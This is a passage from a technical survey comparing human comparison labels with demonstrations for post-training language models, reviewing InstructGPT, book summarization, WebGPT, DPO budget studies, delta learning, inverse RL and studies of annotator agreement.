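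One example shows why a prompt can help so much. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, but the base model produced three more writing assignments, as if the request were the first in a list of exercises. Demonstrations correct this directly because each one shows a request followed by an answer.

The headline result is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning on human labels can improve a model more than making it a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues draw the same conclusion, but only for the kinds of request their customers made. The result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the comparisons and how much from the demonstrations.

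### RLHF against SFT at the same size

A better test of training on comparisons is to compare RLHF and SFT models of the same size. InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73.4 ± 2% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues don't give InstructGPT's size next to this figure, but it very likely has 175 billion parameters too, since all the other models in that comparison do.

This figure and the 85% together give a rough estimate of what each stage contributed. On the Bradley–Terry scale, InstructGPT led the base model by 1.73 and the SFT model by 1.01, which implies that the SFT model led the base model by 0.72, equivalent to a win rate of 67%. By this estimate, SFT supplied about two-fifths of the improvement and RLHF three-fifths.

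Such estimates can be inaccurate. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks phrased as instructions, and this version beat the SFT model only 29.8% of the time. The formula then predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN version 87% of the time, but the direct comparison gave 78 ± 4%. The estimated split between SFT and RLHF is no more reliable, though both stages probably helped a good deal.

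Even when the models were the same size, OpenAI used comparisons in addition to demonstrations rather than replacing demonstrations with them. As in the summarization project, it did not train a model on the extra demonstrations that labelers could have written in the time they spent ranking.

### Short demonstrations for other people's prompts

The demonstrations and rankings also covered different requests. Every test prompt came from a customer, but labelers had made up the prompts for 89% of the demonstrations. Only 1,430 demonstrations used customer prompts, compared with 26,584 rankings. An SFT model trained on 13,000 answers to customer prompts might have done noticeably better without any comparisons.

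The labelers' own prompts also outnumbered the tasks they covered. Labelers often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers turned it into several training items by varying which examples they included.

Most of the demonstrations were short, with a median of 18 tokens for labelers' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. Yet about 46% of customers' requests asked for new text, such as a story or an essay. Because SFT also teaches a model the length of the demonstrations, the SFT model may have answered too briefly. In a separate test, in which models continued toxic passages, labelers liked the SFT model's continuations least, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest this may be because they were very short or degenerate. The main win rates are not adjusted for length, which had explained part of the advantage in the summarization experiments.

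One labeler's prompt asks for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The labeler's demonstration lists nine ingredients without amounts and misspells "zucchini" as "ucchini". The largest InstructGPT model starts with an instruction to bake the dish for 20–25 minutes, then gives a tidy list with quantities. Most of these quantities, including the eight zucchini and the pound of beef, are not in the recipe, and cheese is listed twice. Some shoppers would prefer the labeler's list despite the typo.

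Ouyang and colleagues compare models with each other and report no win rate for InstructGPT against the labelers' demonstrations. Their paper is therefore weaker evidence than the summarization experiments for the claim that comparisons let a model surpass the people who wrote its demonstrations.

### How comparisons helped the baseline

Some of the confounds favored the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues trained several SFT models of each size and kept those with the highest reward-model scores, because these scores predicted labelers' preferences better than loss on held-out demonstrations. The baseline had therefore already benefited from the comparisons. A developer with only demonstrations could not have selected a model this way and might have picked a worse one, in which case 73.4% understates the advantage over demonstrations alone.

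InstructGPT's reinforcement learning also started from a different SFT model than this baseline, one trained for two passes over the demonstrations instead of 16, with some pre-training text mixed in. This difference probably matters less, because the researchers tried several starting points and found that the final models were not very sensitive to the choice.

It isn't clear whether these differences make the advantage of comparisons look larger or smaller on balance than it was. The difference in prompts is probably the most serious, because it gave the RLHF stage about twenty times as many customer prompts with human labels.

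### Other labelers and other prompts

The labelers who judged the models had also supplied the training data, so InstructGPT might have learned their particular tastes. To check, Ouyang and colleagues hired more labelers from the same two companies, who took no screening test and produced no training data. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers. The researchers also split the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the group left out of training, compared with 72.4% for the groups included.

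This makes it unlikely that InstructGPT succeeded by pleasing a few individuals, but it doesn't rule out tastes that most labelers share or that the instructions encourage. For example, the researchers told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that nobody can accurately predict the result. The researchers suspect their instruction was partly responsible.

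The test prompts might also have favored InstructGPT, because customers had written them for an early version of it. So the researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. These are often the start of a text for the model to continue, such as an outline for an essay on John von Neumann that breaks off after the first heading. The results were similar, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

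Both checks included the SFT models, so they also support the finding that labelers preferred RLHF to SFT. They can't correct for the differences in training data, because changing the judges or the prompts doesn't change what the models were trained on.

### Where the advantage disappeared

InstructGPT's lead over the SFT model did not extend to every standard test. The table gives the 175-billion-parameter models' scores when the prompt contains no worked examples. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and in SQuADv2 and DROP, it answers questions about a passage. The translation score, BLEU, measures overlap with a human translation.

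| Test | Base model | SFT | RLHF without pre-training text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Without the pre-training text, RLHF did worse than SFT on all four tests, and much worse on SQuADv2 and translation. Mixing in the text recovered most of the loss on those two, but InstructGPT still translated worse than the SFT model. On DROP, SFT alone lowered the score almost as much as RLHF did. Much of that loss may have come from answering in the wrong form, because the SFT model matched the base model once the prompt included worked examples (35.9 against 35.3). InstructGPT scored 33.3 with the same examples.

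On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, human evaluators found that the larger InstructGPT models gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, which was preferred to a much larger model on customers' requests, did slightly worse on this test than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

In automatic grading of the largest models, the SFT model's answers were true 52% of the time but both true and informative only 27% of the time, so it often avoided falsehoods by saying little. InstructGPT, which was also trained with RLHF, scored 71% and 69%. The real gap may be smaller, since two colleagues pointed out to the researchers that the automatic grades overstated the gains from RLHF.

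### What a ranking cost

Ouyang and colleagues write that comparisons are "not necessarily the most efficient way of providing an alignment signal", and suggest that labelers could instead edit the model's answers or criticize them in words.

Their paper can't settle the question because it doesn't report how long the labelers worked. In the checklist for the conference version, Ouyang and colleagues confirm that they also left out the labelers' hourly pay and the total amount paid.

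The labeling procedure suggests that ranking took some time. Labelers graded each answer from 1 to 7 and answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the answers. Doing this for nine answers could easily take longer than writing a demonstration of 18 tokens, or about a dozen words. For an essay, ranking would probably be quicker than writing. Ranking nine answers also yielded up to 36 pairs, so it could still have been a better use of labelers' time even when it took longer.

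The researchers also proposed simpler training methods, including imitating a subset of the answers in the comparison data. OpenAI used a similar method for its product text-davinci-002. According to *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong discussion, OpenAI later disclosed that this model had learned by SFT from demonstrations and from model answers that labelers rated 7 out of 7. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used RLHF with PPO. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes the same difference. A rating relies on people judging a finished answer, as a comparison does, though it is not a comparison. Text-davinci-002 therefore learned from such judgments without any reinforcement learning.

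### How far a thousand demonstrations go

If InstructGPT's demonstrations were short and poorly matched to customers' requests, better ones might have produced a stronger SFT model. The project's own results support this. Relevance mattered more than quantity, since the roughly 13,000 demonstrations trained a better model for customers than about a million FLAN examples did.

*LIMA* (2023), short for "Less Is More for Alignment", took this idea further. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the paper fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. InstructGPT's SFT dataset had more than twelve times as many. *LIMA* describes the results as competitive on a wide range of prompts.

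One explanation is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and skills in pre-training and that later training mostly selects a style. This resembles OpenAI's suggestion that InstructGPT's training unlocked existing skills. If the hypothesis is right, a few hundred good demonstrations might achieve much of what post-training can, and further demonstrations or comparisons would add less. But *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that success with few examples doesn't fully validate the hypothesis. Such results show that superficial changes can achieve some of the effect of post-training, but they don't measure how much those changes leave out.

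Later work has repeated the basic finding. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) notes that studies have repeatedly found that small, curated datasets can match or beat large, weakly filtered ones. *LIMI* (2025) reports an extreme case for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. A model trained on 78 curated examples scored 73.5% on the AgencyBench test, compared with 47.8% for one trained on 10,000 examples from a coding dataset.

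But a small dataset has no advantage in itself. On another average in the same paper, a model trained on 260 examples from a different source scored 39.2%, slightly below the 40.9% of the model trained on 10,000. The content of the 78 examples must have mattered, and they may have helped more partly because they resembled the test more closely than the coding examples did.

These studies compare demonstrations with other demonstrations, so they don't show that good demonstrations can replace comparisons. They do give reason to doubt that InstructGPT's SFT model shows how much demonstrations can achieve. They also don't show that good demonstrations are easy to produce. *LIMA* names the mental effort of constructing examples as its method's main limitation and says this effort is hard to scale up. Producing a thousand such examples might take as long as producing many thousands of InstructGPT's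 demonstrations.

They also report that their model was less robust than commercial ones. It usually answered well, but an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often led to a weak response. Comparisons are better suited to this problem than demonstrations because they cover the model's own mistakes.

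## Experiments that set comparisons against demonstrations

OpenAI came close to running the missing experiment when it trained GPT-3 models to summarize novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had the same trained labelers write demonstrations and make comparisons under the same guidelines, and recorded how long each task took.

### An hour of comparing and an hour of writing

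The novels averaged more than 100,000 words, far more than the model could read at once. The system therefore cut each book into passages and summarized each one. It then joined the summaries and summarized the result, repeating this until one summary remained. To save labelers' time, the researchers measured efficiency only on passages from the start of each book.

They ran SFT on a 6-billion-parameter policy three times, using about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. For each of the two smaller datasets, they also collected about one comparison of the resulting model's summaries per demonstration, trained a reward model and ran one round of reinforcement learning. Each of these datasets could then be extended in two ways, with one model learning from about twice as many demonstrations and another from the original demonstrations plus the comparisons.

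Labelers took 2.5 minutes to read a passage, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to choose between two. They usually made three comparisons per passage, which spread out the reading time, so each comparison averaged 1.8 minutes and each demonstration 6.5. The hours below are calculated from these averages.

| Demonstrations already used | Labels added | Labeler hours added | Outcome |
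|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 demonstrations | 542 | About equal to the next row |
| 5,000 | 5,000 comparisons | 150 | About equal to the row above |
| 10,000 | 10,000 demonstrations | 1,083 | Clearly worse than the next row |
| 10,000 | 10,000 comparisons | 300 | Clearly better than the row above |

This is direct evidence for the strong conclusion. Once the model had 5,000 demonstrations, 150 hours of comparing improved it about as much as 542 hours of writing. Once it had 10,000, comparing improved it more than writing did, in less than a third of the time. Part of the time saved came from having labelers make several comparisons for each passage they read. The researchers found it hard to do the same for demonstrations, because labelers who wrote several summaries of one passage wrote much the same thing each time. But even at one comparison per passage, 5,000 comparisons would have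 taken only 333 hours.

Length probably doesn't explain the result either. Drawing on lessons from the Reddit project, the researchers told labelers to judge how well each summary used its length. They report that length then had little effect on the ratings.

Every model's first 5,000 labels were demonstrations, so the experiment did not test whether comparisons would have been more useful at that stage. The training method also changed with the type of label. The models that received comparisons were trained on many summaries they had generated themselves, while the others were only trained to imitate more demonstrations. The experiment therefore shows an advantage for comparisons combined with reinforcement learning, and the additional demonstrations might have produced better results with a different training method.

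For 40 popular books published in 2020, Wu and colleagues had two labelers each read the whole book, which took over 12 hours on average, and spend more than an hour summarizing it. Their summaries were much better on average than the best model's, although a little over 5% of the model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, a rating that human-written ones sometimes got. Comparisons can thus be the better use of labelers' time even when the model remains worse than the labelers. Despite more labeling, the final 175-billion-parameter model was noticeably worse than the previous one, and the researchers found no good explanation.

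### WebGPT and its own demonstrators

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), another OpenAI project, tested whether a model could surpass careful demonstrators. The project gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it to answer questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model searched for pages, quoted passages from them and wrote an answer with references. Contractors supplied demonstrations by answering questions with the same browser. Training could not have started with comparisons alone, because the base model didn't know the browser's commands.

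In the best system, a reward model picked the best of 64 answers sampled from the SFT model. Labelers preferred these answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. This is better evidence for the modest conclusion than the wins over Reddit posters' summaries, because the demonstrators usually had a university degree, earned an hourly wage and spent about 15 minutes on an answer, and their instructions emphasized nearly the same criteria as the labelers'. But 56% is a narrow win over the average demonstrator, and the best demonstrators may still have written better answers than the model.

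Comparing saved less time here than it did with novels, since each comparison took about 10 minutes. Labelers had to read two answers with their references, and the full procedure also included rating the sources and marking how well the references supported each claim. Most of these extra steps were usually optional. The researchers didn't ask labelers to check independently whether claims were true, because they considered this too difficult and subjective.

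The labeling budgets were very unequal. Contractors spent about 1,550 hours on the 6,209 demonstrations and about 2,670 hours on the 16,000 comparisons that trained the reward model. In those 2,670 hours, they could have written about 10,700 more demonstrations, for 2.7 times as many in total.

Nakano and colleagues report enough data to estimate roughly what the extra demonstrations would have achieved. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the SFT model's score by about 0.13 on the Bradley–Terry scale. At that rate, the extra demonstrations would have added 0.19, and the resulting model would have beaten the actual SFT model 55% of the time. In direct tests, reinforcement learning beat the SFT model 58% of the time, and best-of-64 sampling beat it 68% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these figures into win rates against the demonstrators.

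| System with 175 billion parameters | Win rate against demonstrators |
|---|---|
| SFT | 37% (estimate) |
| SFT with 10,700 more demonstrations | 42% (estimate) |
| Reinforcement learning | 45% (estimate) |
| Best of 64 from the SFT model | 56% (measured) |

If these estimates are about right, more demonstrations would have closed more than half the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning. Best-of-64 sampling would still have been clearly ahead, though it uses much more compute per answer. The calculation extrapolates beyond the data, so the order of the middle two rows is uncertain.

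The gap between SFT and reinforcement learning also depended on how well the researchers had tuned the SFT model. Much of the original gap closed when they adjusted the number of passes over the demonstrations and the randomness of sampling. A poorly tuned SFT baseline could easily make training on comparisons look more effective than it is.

### Dividing a fixed budget

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) compared different ways of dividing a fixed number of labeled examples between SFT and DPO. Each run used between 100 and 20,000 examples for one task. All, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of them were demonstrations for SFT, and the rest were preference pairs for DPO. The study included more than 1,000 training runs on open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, covering summarization, general helpfulness, following precise instructions and grade-school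 math.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations gave the best results. With more examples, the best mixtures usually consisted mostly of preference pairs. On three of the tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

Training without any demonstrations worked badly, particularly in math. The researchers wanted answers that worked through a problem in steps, but the base model often gave only a word or a short phrase. DPO penalizes departures from the reference policy, which made it hard to teach a format that the reference policy rarely used. When the researchers moved a tenth of a 10,000-example budget to SFT, the model learned the format and solved many more problems. This is another case of the difficulty with premise 2, that people can't choose a good answer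 if the model never gives one.

For those results, the researchers assumed that a demonstration and a preference pair cost the same. They then repeated the analysis with demonstrations costing from one-fifth to ten times as much as a pair. Beyond a small initial amount, demonstrations were worth buying only when they were much cheaper than preference pairs.

The prices cited for human labels don't clearly show that comparisons are cheaper. Raghavendra and colleagues cite one estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and a separate project's cost of $0.67 for a comparison. They describe the ratio of demonstration cost to comparison cost as between 2:1 and 1:1, but these figures put it between 1.5:1 and 0.75:1, so a comparison might cost more than a demonstration. The two prices also come from different tasks, whereas the labelers for the novels did both jobs on the same passages.

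The two kinds of data also differed in more than the label. For summarization, the demonstrations were the Reddit posters' own summaries, while the pairs came from Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons, in which OpenAI's models wrote many of the summaries. DPO may have helped partly because the preferred summaries were better than the posters'. In math, the difference probably favored SFT, because its problems came from the same collection as the test and DPO's came from another.

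### When the better answer is still a bad one

A simple control can separate the quality of the preferred answers from the information in the choice between answers. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on the preferred answers alone and use DPO to train another copy on the same answers paired with the rejected ones.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, did this with answers worse than those the model could already write. They took UltraFeedback, removed the answers written by models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better, and trained two Llama models that had already learned to follow instructions on the rest. The scores below are averages over eight standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other skills.

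| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Imitating the preferred answers made both models worse, as one would expect when a model imitates weaker ones. DPO used the same preferred answers along with the rejected ones and made both models slightly better, so the rejected answers must have provided something useful. Geng and colleagues call the difference in quality between the two answers the delta, and propose that a model can learn from it even when both answers are worse than its own.

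An experiment on a deliberately trivial feature, the number of bold section headings in a response, shows how the two methods differ. Llama 3.2 3B normally used 5.9 headings, and it used 4.4 after SFT on responses with three. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two then raised the number to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Reversing the preference cut the number to 1.1, while training on pairs with three headings in both responses barely changed it. The pairs that favored three headings over two taught the model that more were better but not how many were enough, whereas SFT pulls the model toward three whether it starts above or below that number.

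The same property lets a model surpass its teachers on real tasks but also makes it easy to go too far. Reward models have a related weakness because comparisons identify only differences in reward.

Geng and colleagues next tested the idea on the training recipe for Tülu 3. In the original recipe, answers to 271,000 prompts came from strong models, some with over 70 billion parameters, and scoring them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Geng's team replaced every preferred answer with one from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected answer with one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better, without having anyone compare the two.

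After DPO on these pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model averaged 63.4 on 11 tests, compared with 63.0 for the original recipe and 57.2 before DPO. The researchers also had the two Qwen models answer the prompts from the preference data for OLMo 2 7B, another open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Training OLMo on these pairs worked about as well as training it on the original data (55.0 against 54.8). For Tülu and OLMo, at least, a developer could have used two small models instead of an expensive AI judge and much larger models to write the answers.

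Qwen 2.5 3B scored 57.5 on average, about the same as Tülu before DPO, but it did much better on the hardest math test, scoring 63.1 to Tülu's 31.2. Part of the gain could come from imitating a model that was better at math. A test of grade-school math is a clearer case because Llama 3.2 3B was no better at it than Tülu, scoring 75.7 to Tülu's 76.0. Training on that model's answers, paired with those of the 1-billion-parameter version, raised Tülu's score to 81.5.

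Geng and colleagues then paired answers from every combination of seven Qwen models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Tülu generally improved more when the paired answers differed more in quality, but the gain leveled off once the difference reached about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Training Tülu to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 14- or 32-billion-parameter models made it worse than it was before DPO. In these runs, training lowered the probability of both answers. The researchers suspect that this taught Tülu to avoid answers that were much better than its own.

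They also prove that learning from a difference can work in a much simpler setting, where a student and two teachers each sort points into two classes with a linear rule. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher match the correct rule, with 1 for a perfect match. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels improves it, given enough dimensions and suitable training settings, if

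$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 s.$$

The left side is the useful signal in the difference between the teachers. On the right, $s$ measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's error. With many dimensions, $s$ is close to zero for most teachers, because unrelated errors rarely align.

Suppose the student classifies 80% of points correctly and the teachers only 60% and 53%, which corresponds to values of about 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The condition then holds whenever $s$ is below 0.09. If the student classifies 90% correctly, the limit falls to about 0.02, so the same teachers become less useful as the student improves. Training also has to stop before the student starts to learn the teachers' errors.

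These gains don't depend on judging being easier than writing. In the Tülu experiment, a simple rule marked the stronger model's answer as preferred, although GPT-4o agreed with that choice 80.5% of the time. Using GPT-4o's labels instead gave a slightly lower average score, 62.9 compared with 63.4. If a known difference in skill can replace a judge, developers could also pair a careful demonstration with a hasty one without having anyone compare them. The experiment doesn't show how well this would work with people, because models wrote all the answers.

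### Learning a reward from demonstrations

A demonstration can be treated as a choice from a very long menu. Zeng and colleagues express this by looking for the reward $r$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log \pi^*_r(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi^*_r$ is the policy that best trades off this reward against the KL penalty. A comparison reveals which of two answers a labeler prefers, and by the same reasoning a demonstration reveals which answer the labeler prefers among all possible ones.

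Zeng and colleagues point out that this reasoning has a weakness because it assumes the person knows every option. A labeler who writes a dull joke may not have thought of a funnier one, but the method still treats the joke as evidence of the labeler's taste. If people can recognize better answers than they can write, a reward learned from demonstrations should miss the information about those answers that comparisons could add.

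In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) provide some evidence on how much of RLHF's advantage depends on that addition and how much comes from training against a reward at all. They used GPT-5.1 to write 4,000 demonstrations of helpful and harmless answers, half for adults and half for children, and trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, which could already follow instructions.

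Their method, PARED, represents each answer with eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, the mix of topics, and the length. A simple classifier learns to use these numbers to tell the demonstrations from the policy's answers. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration. As the policy improves, the researchers retrain the classifier on the policy's latest answers.

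The table gives win rates against the original Qwen model, excluding ties, as judged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The DPO runs treated each demonstration as preferred to one of the policy's own answers. The run in the last row used the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward and did not train on the demonstrations during that stage.

| Training | Starting from the original model | Starting after SFT |
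|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | not applicable |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| Judge's scores as reward | 72.4% | 73.8% |

PARED added almost seven points to the SFT model without any new demonstrations or comparisons. The learned reward therefore extracted something useful from the demonstrations that SFT had not. PARED's lead over DPO is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

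PARED did worse than SFT when it started from the original model, without any SFT first, so a learned reward doesn't always remove the need for imitation. But when the researchers removed length from the eight numbers, PARED reached 84.6% from the same starting point. PARED also beat SFT with only 500 demonstrations, by 64.6% to 57.9%.

The policy learned to exploit answer length. In one run, the researchers trained the classifier only once, and the policy's average answer grew from 574 tokens at the SFT starting point to 1,480, with a win rate of only 58.1%. Retraining the classifier kept answers near 650 tokens. Reward models trained on human choices suffer from the same overoptimization, but this correction needed no new human labels because the researchers could compare the old demonstrations with the policy's new answers. A reward model trained on comparisons would ordinarily need people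 to compare the new answers.

The results depend on comparisons more than the method's name suggests. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores came from Google's Gemma 3 27B, so the reward partly reflected that model's standards. When Wiliński and colleagues trained a smaller Gemma model instead of Qwen, those scores alone gave a win rate of 75.9% after SFT, well above PARED's 61.8%. A language model also wrote the demonstrations, and another judged the results. The confidence intervals don't account for differences between training runs.

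The Qwen experiment shows that training against a reward can help even when the labels are demonstrations, so comparisons may not account for all of RLHF's lead over SFT. Wiliński and colleagues didn't train a model on human comparisons, so their experiment doesn't show how much of InstructGPT's lead came from training against a reward.

### Written feedback as a third label

A labeler can also read an answer and write down what is wrong with it. This takes judgment, like a comparison, but the labeler also has to put the criticism into words. A model then revises the answer, and SFT trains on the revision.

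In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues trained a model to summarize using only 100 pieces of written feedback, and reported a win rate of 51.0 ± 5.0% against human-written summaries. The demonstration datasets in OpenAI's projects were at least fifty times as large. The result is weak evidence that 100 comments can bring a model to the level of a careful writer, because the margin of error is wide and the human summaries may have differed in quality from those in the group's larger study the following year. In that study, no model trained by fine-tuning alone won more than 31.3% of contests with the annotators' careful summaries.

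Written feedback plausibly carries more useful information than a choice, because a comment such as "this leaves out why she was upset" identifies the fault. But it helps only if the training method can use that information. OpenAI's researchers had trouble using feedback more detailed than a choice in both 2021 projects. Wu and colleagues had labelers highlight mistakes in summaries, but training on the highlights first did not improve the reward model. They describe this attempt as very exploratory. Nakano and colleagues tried to make their reward model predict labelers' more detailed ratings along with their choices, but its accuracy did not improve significantly. They even discarded the difference between "better" and "much better".

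### Which methods have faced each other

These experiments provide reasonably direct comparisons between several pairs of methods in the label-by-method table. The entry for Swamy and colleagues refers to their Pythia experiments, which compared a simplified form of RLHF with ordinary DPO.

| Methods | Closest contest | Held equal | Main remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and RLHF | Wu and colleagues | Labelers, guidelines, approximate number of labels | RLHF also used demonstrations and the policy's own answers |
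| SFT and DPO | Raghavendra and colleagues | Number of examples, base model | Prompts and who wrote the answers |
| SFT and inverse reinforcement learning | Wiliński and colleagues | Demonstrations, original model | An AI judge's scores helped to define the reward |
| DPO and fine-tuning on chosen answers | Geng and colleagues | Pairs, starting model | Only DPO used the rejected answers |
| DPO and RLHF | Swamy and colleagues | Human comparisons, loss function | New answers from the policy |

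These experiments leave out the two tests that would best isolate the effect of the type of label. One would compare inverse reinforcement learning with RLHF, using human labels and equal labeling hours. The other would compare SFT on careful demonstrations with SFT on model answers that labelers chose in the same amount of time.

In their project on novels, Wu and colleagues had nearly everything needed to compare inverse reinforcement learning with RLHF: 20,000 demonstrations, measured labeling times and a working reinforcement learning system. They could have started from the model trained on 10,000 demonstrations, learned one reward from the other 10,000 and another from about 36,000 comparisons, and trained a policy against each. At 1.8 minutes each, the comparisons would have taken about as long as the second 10,000 demonstrations, which took 1,083 hours.

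## Measurements of judging and writing in people and in models

The experiments so far don't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of training. Researchers can test the first two premises without training a model, by checking whether a model's answers match careful human ones, how reliably people judge answers, and whether a model can pick out the best of its own samples.

### Careful writers against a model

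Premise 2, that a model's samples include answers better than the labelers', is easier to satisfy when the labelers write badly. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues hired six freelance writers to produce better reference summaries than the standard datasets offer. They picked the writers after a trial on five articles and paid them $4 for each summary of about 50 words, which took 12 to 15 minutes to write. The articles came from CNN/DailyMail and from XSUM, a BBC collection that uses each article's bold opening as its reference summary. Crowd workers rated the summaries.

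| Source of summary | Faithful to the article | Coherence (1 to 5) | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

Instruct Davinci (text-davinci-002, the OpenAI model described earlier) easily beat the dataset references but only matched the freelancers. When the researchers added five XSUM references to the prompt as examples, the share of the model's XSUM summaries that were faithful fell from 97% to 77%.

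In a blind test, six annotators then compared the model's summaries with the freelancers' on the same 100 pairs. The two sets had nearly the same average length (52.0 and 53.2 words), and the annotators liked them equally overall. The model wrote only one summary per pair, so picking the best of several might have put it ahead. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which model summaries beat those of freelance authors up to 84% of the time, though the typical figure was presumably lower.

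Experts are harder for models to beat than amateurs are. *ALFA* (2025), a project on training models to ask patients good questions, used a language model to compare its models' questions with ones from a Reddit forum for medical advice. Forum members with verified credentials won 50.5% of the comparisons, and other members won 35.9%. The gap between the two groups is approximate because they had replied to different patients, but the models clearly beat the amateurs and only tied with the experts, as one would expect from the invented example of best-of-N sampling.

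### Uneven writing and steadier judging

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, gives a widely repeated account of why comparisons work. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations after 27,540. Its researchers had checked 180 of them against samples from the SFT model and found, to their surprise, that the samples were often as good. They then shifted their effort to comparisons and collected more than a million.

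The report's explanation is that even skilled annotators write unevenly, so SFT teaches the model their worst answers along with their best, and the skill of the best writers limits what it can learn. People are "arguably" more consistent when they compare two answers. They can also give useful feedback on answers they couldn't have written, much as people who can't paint can still criticize a painting.

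Meta had some evidence for the first part. Demonstrations from different vendors produced models of markedly different quality, and replacing millions of outside examples with a few thousand careful ones improved the results. But Meta's report doesn't measure whether people judge more consistently than they write. Variation in writing also isn't always a fault. Two good emails to a professor can differ in every sentence, and their writers might still agree about which of two other emails is worse.

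Zhang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed little when judging summaries. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators reached 0.07 on which summary was better overall and 0.32 on which contained more facts. Each annotator consistently leaned toward either the model's summaries or the freelancers', so they probably disagreed more because of taste than carelessness. Agreement is also bound to be low when two answers are about equally good.

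One annotator had also written summaries for the project, so this person's choices are the study's closest thing to a direct test of premise 1. The annotator paraphrased heavily when writing, but when judging chose the model's summaries, which copied much more from the article, 57% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on comparisons might benefit from such differences between how people write and how they rate. With 100 pairs, though, the standard error is about five percentage points, so this annotator may have had no preference.

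Judging is also more consistent when the answers differ more. Meta's annotators marked how much better their chosen answer was. On helpfulness, Meta's reward model predicted 80.7% of the choices that annotators called "significantly better", but only 54.7% of those they called "negligibly better" or were unsure about. *Llama 2* reports that annotators also agreed with each other more when the answers were more distinct. If a model's samples become more alike as it improves, its developers will learn less from each comparison.

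### Judging answers that are out of reach

Premise 1 matters most for answers that the judge couldn't have written. A direct test would collect each person's own attempt, have the same person judge attempts better than their own, and check those judgments against an independent standard. Recent studies use parts of this design.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) compares expert predictions with an independent standard, the results of A/B tests. In these tests, which companies often run, different visitors see two versions of a web page and the company counts which version does better. Fifteen experts in A/B testing predicted the winners of 50 past tests. They were right 48.5% of the time, about the same as chance, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. Their confident predictions were no better (49.3%).

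The experts nonetheless agreed with each other well, with a kappa of 0.53 (again, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). If they picked each side about equally often, two of them agreed on roughly 77% of the tests. If their errors had been independent and every test equally hard, that much agreement would imply an accuracy of about 86%. The actual errors were shared. If the judgments of $n$ people have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

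$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

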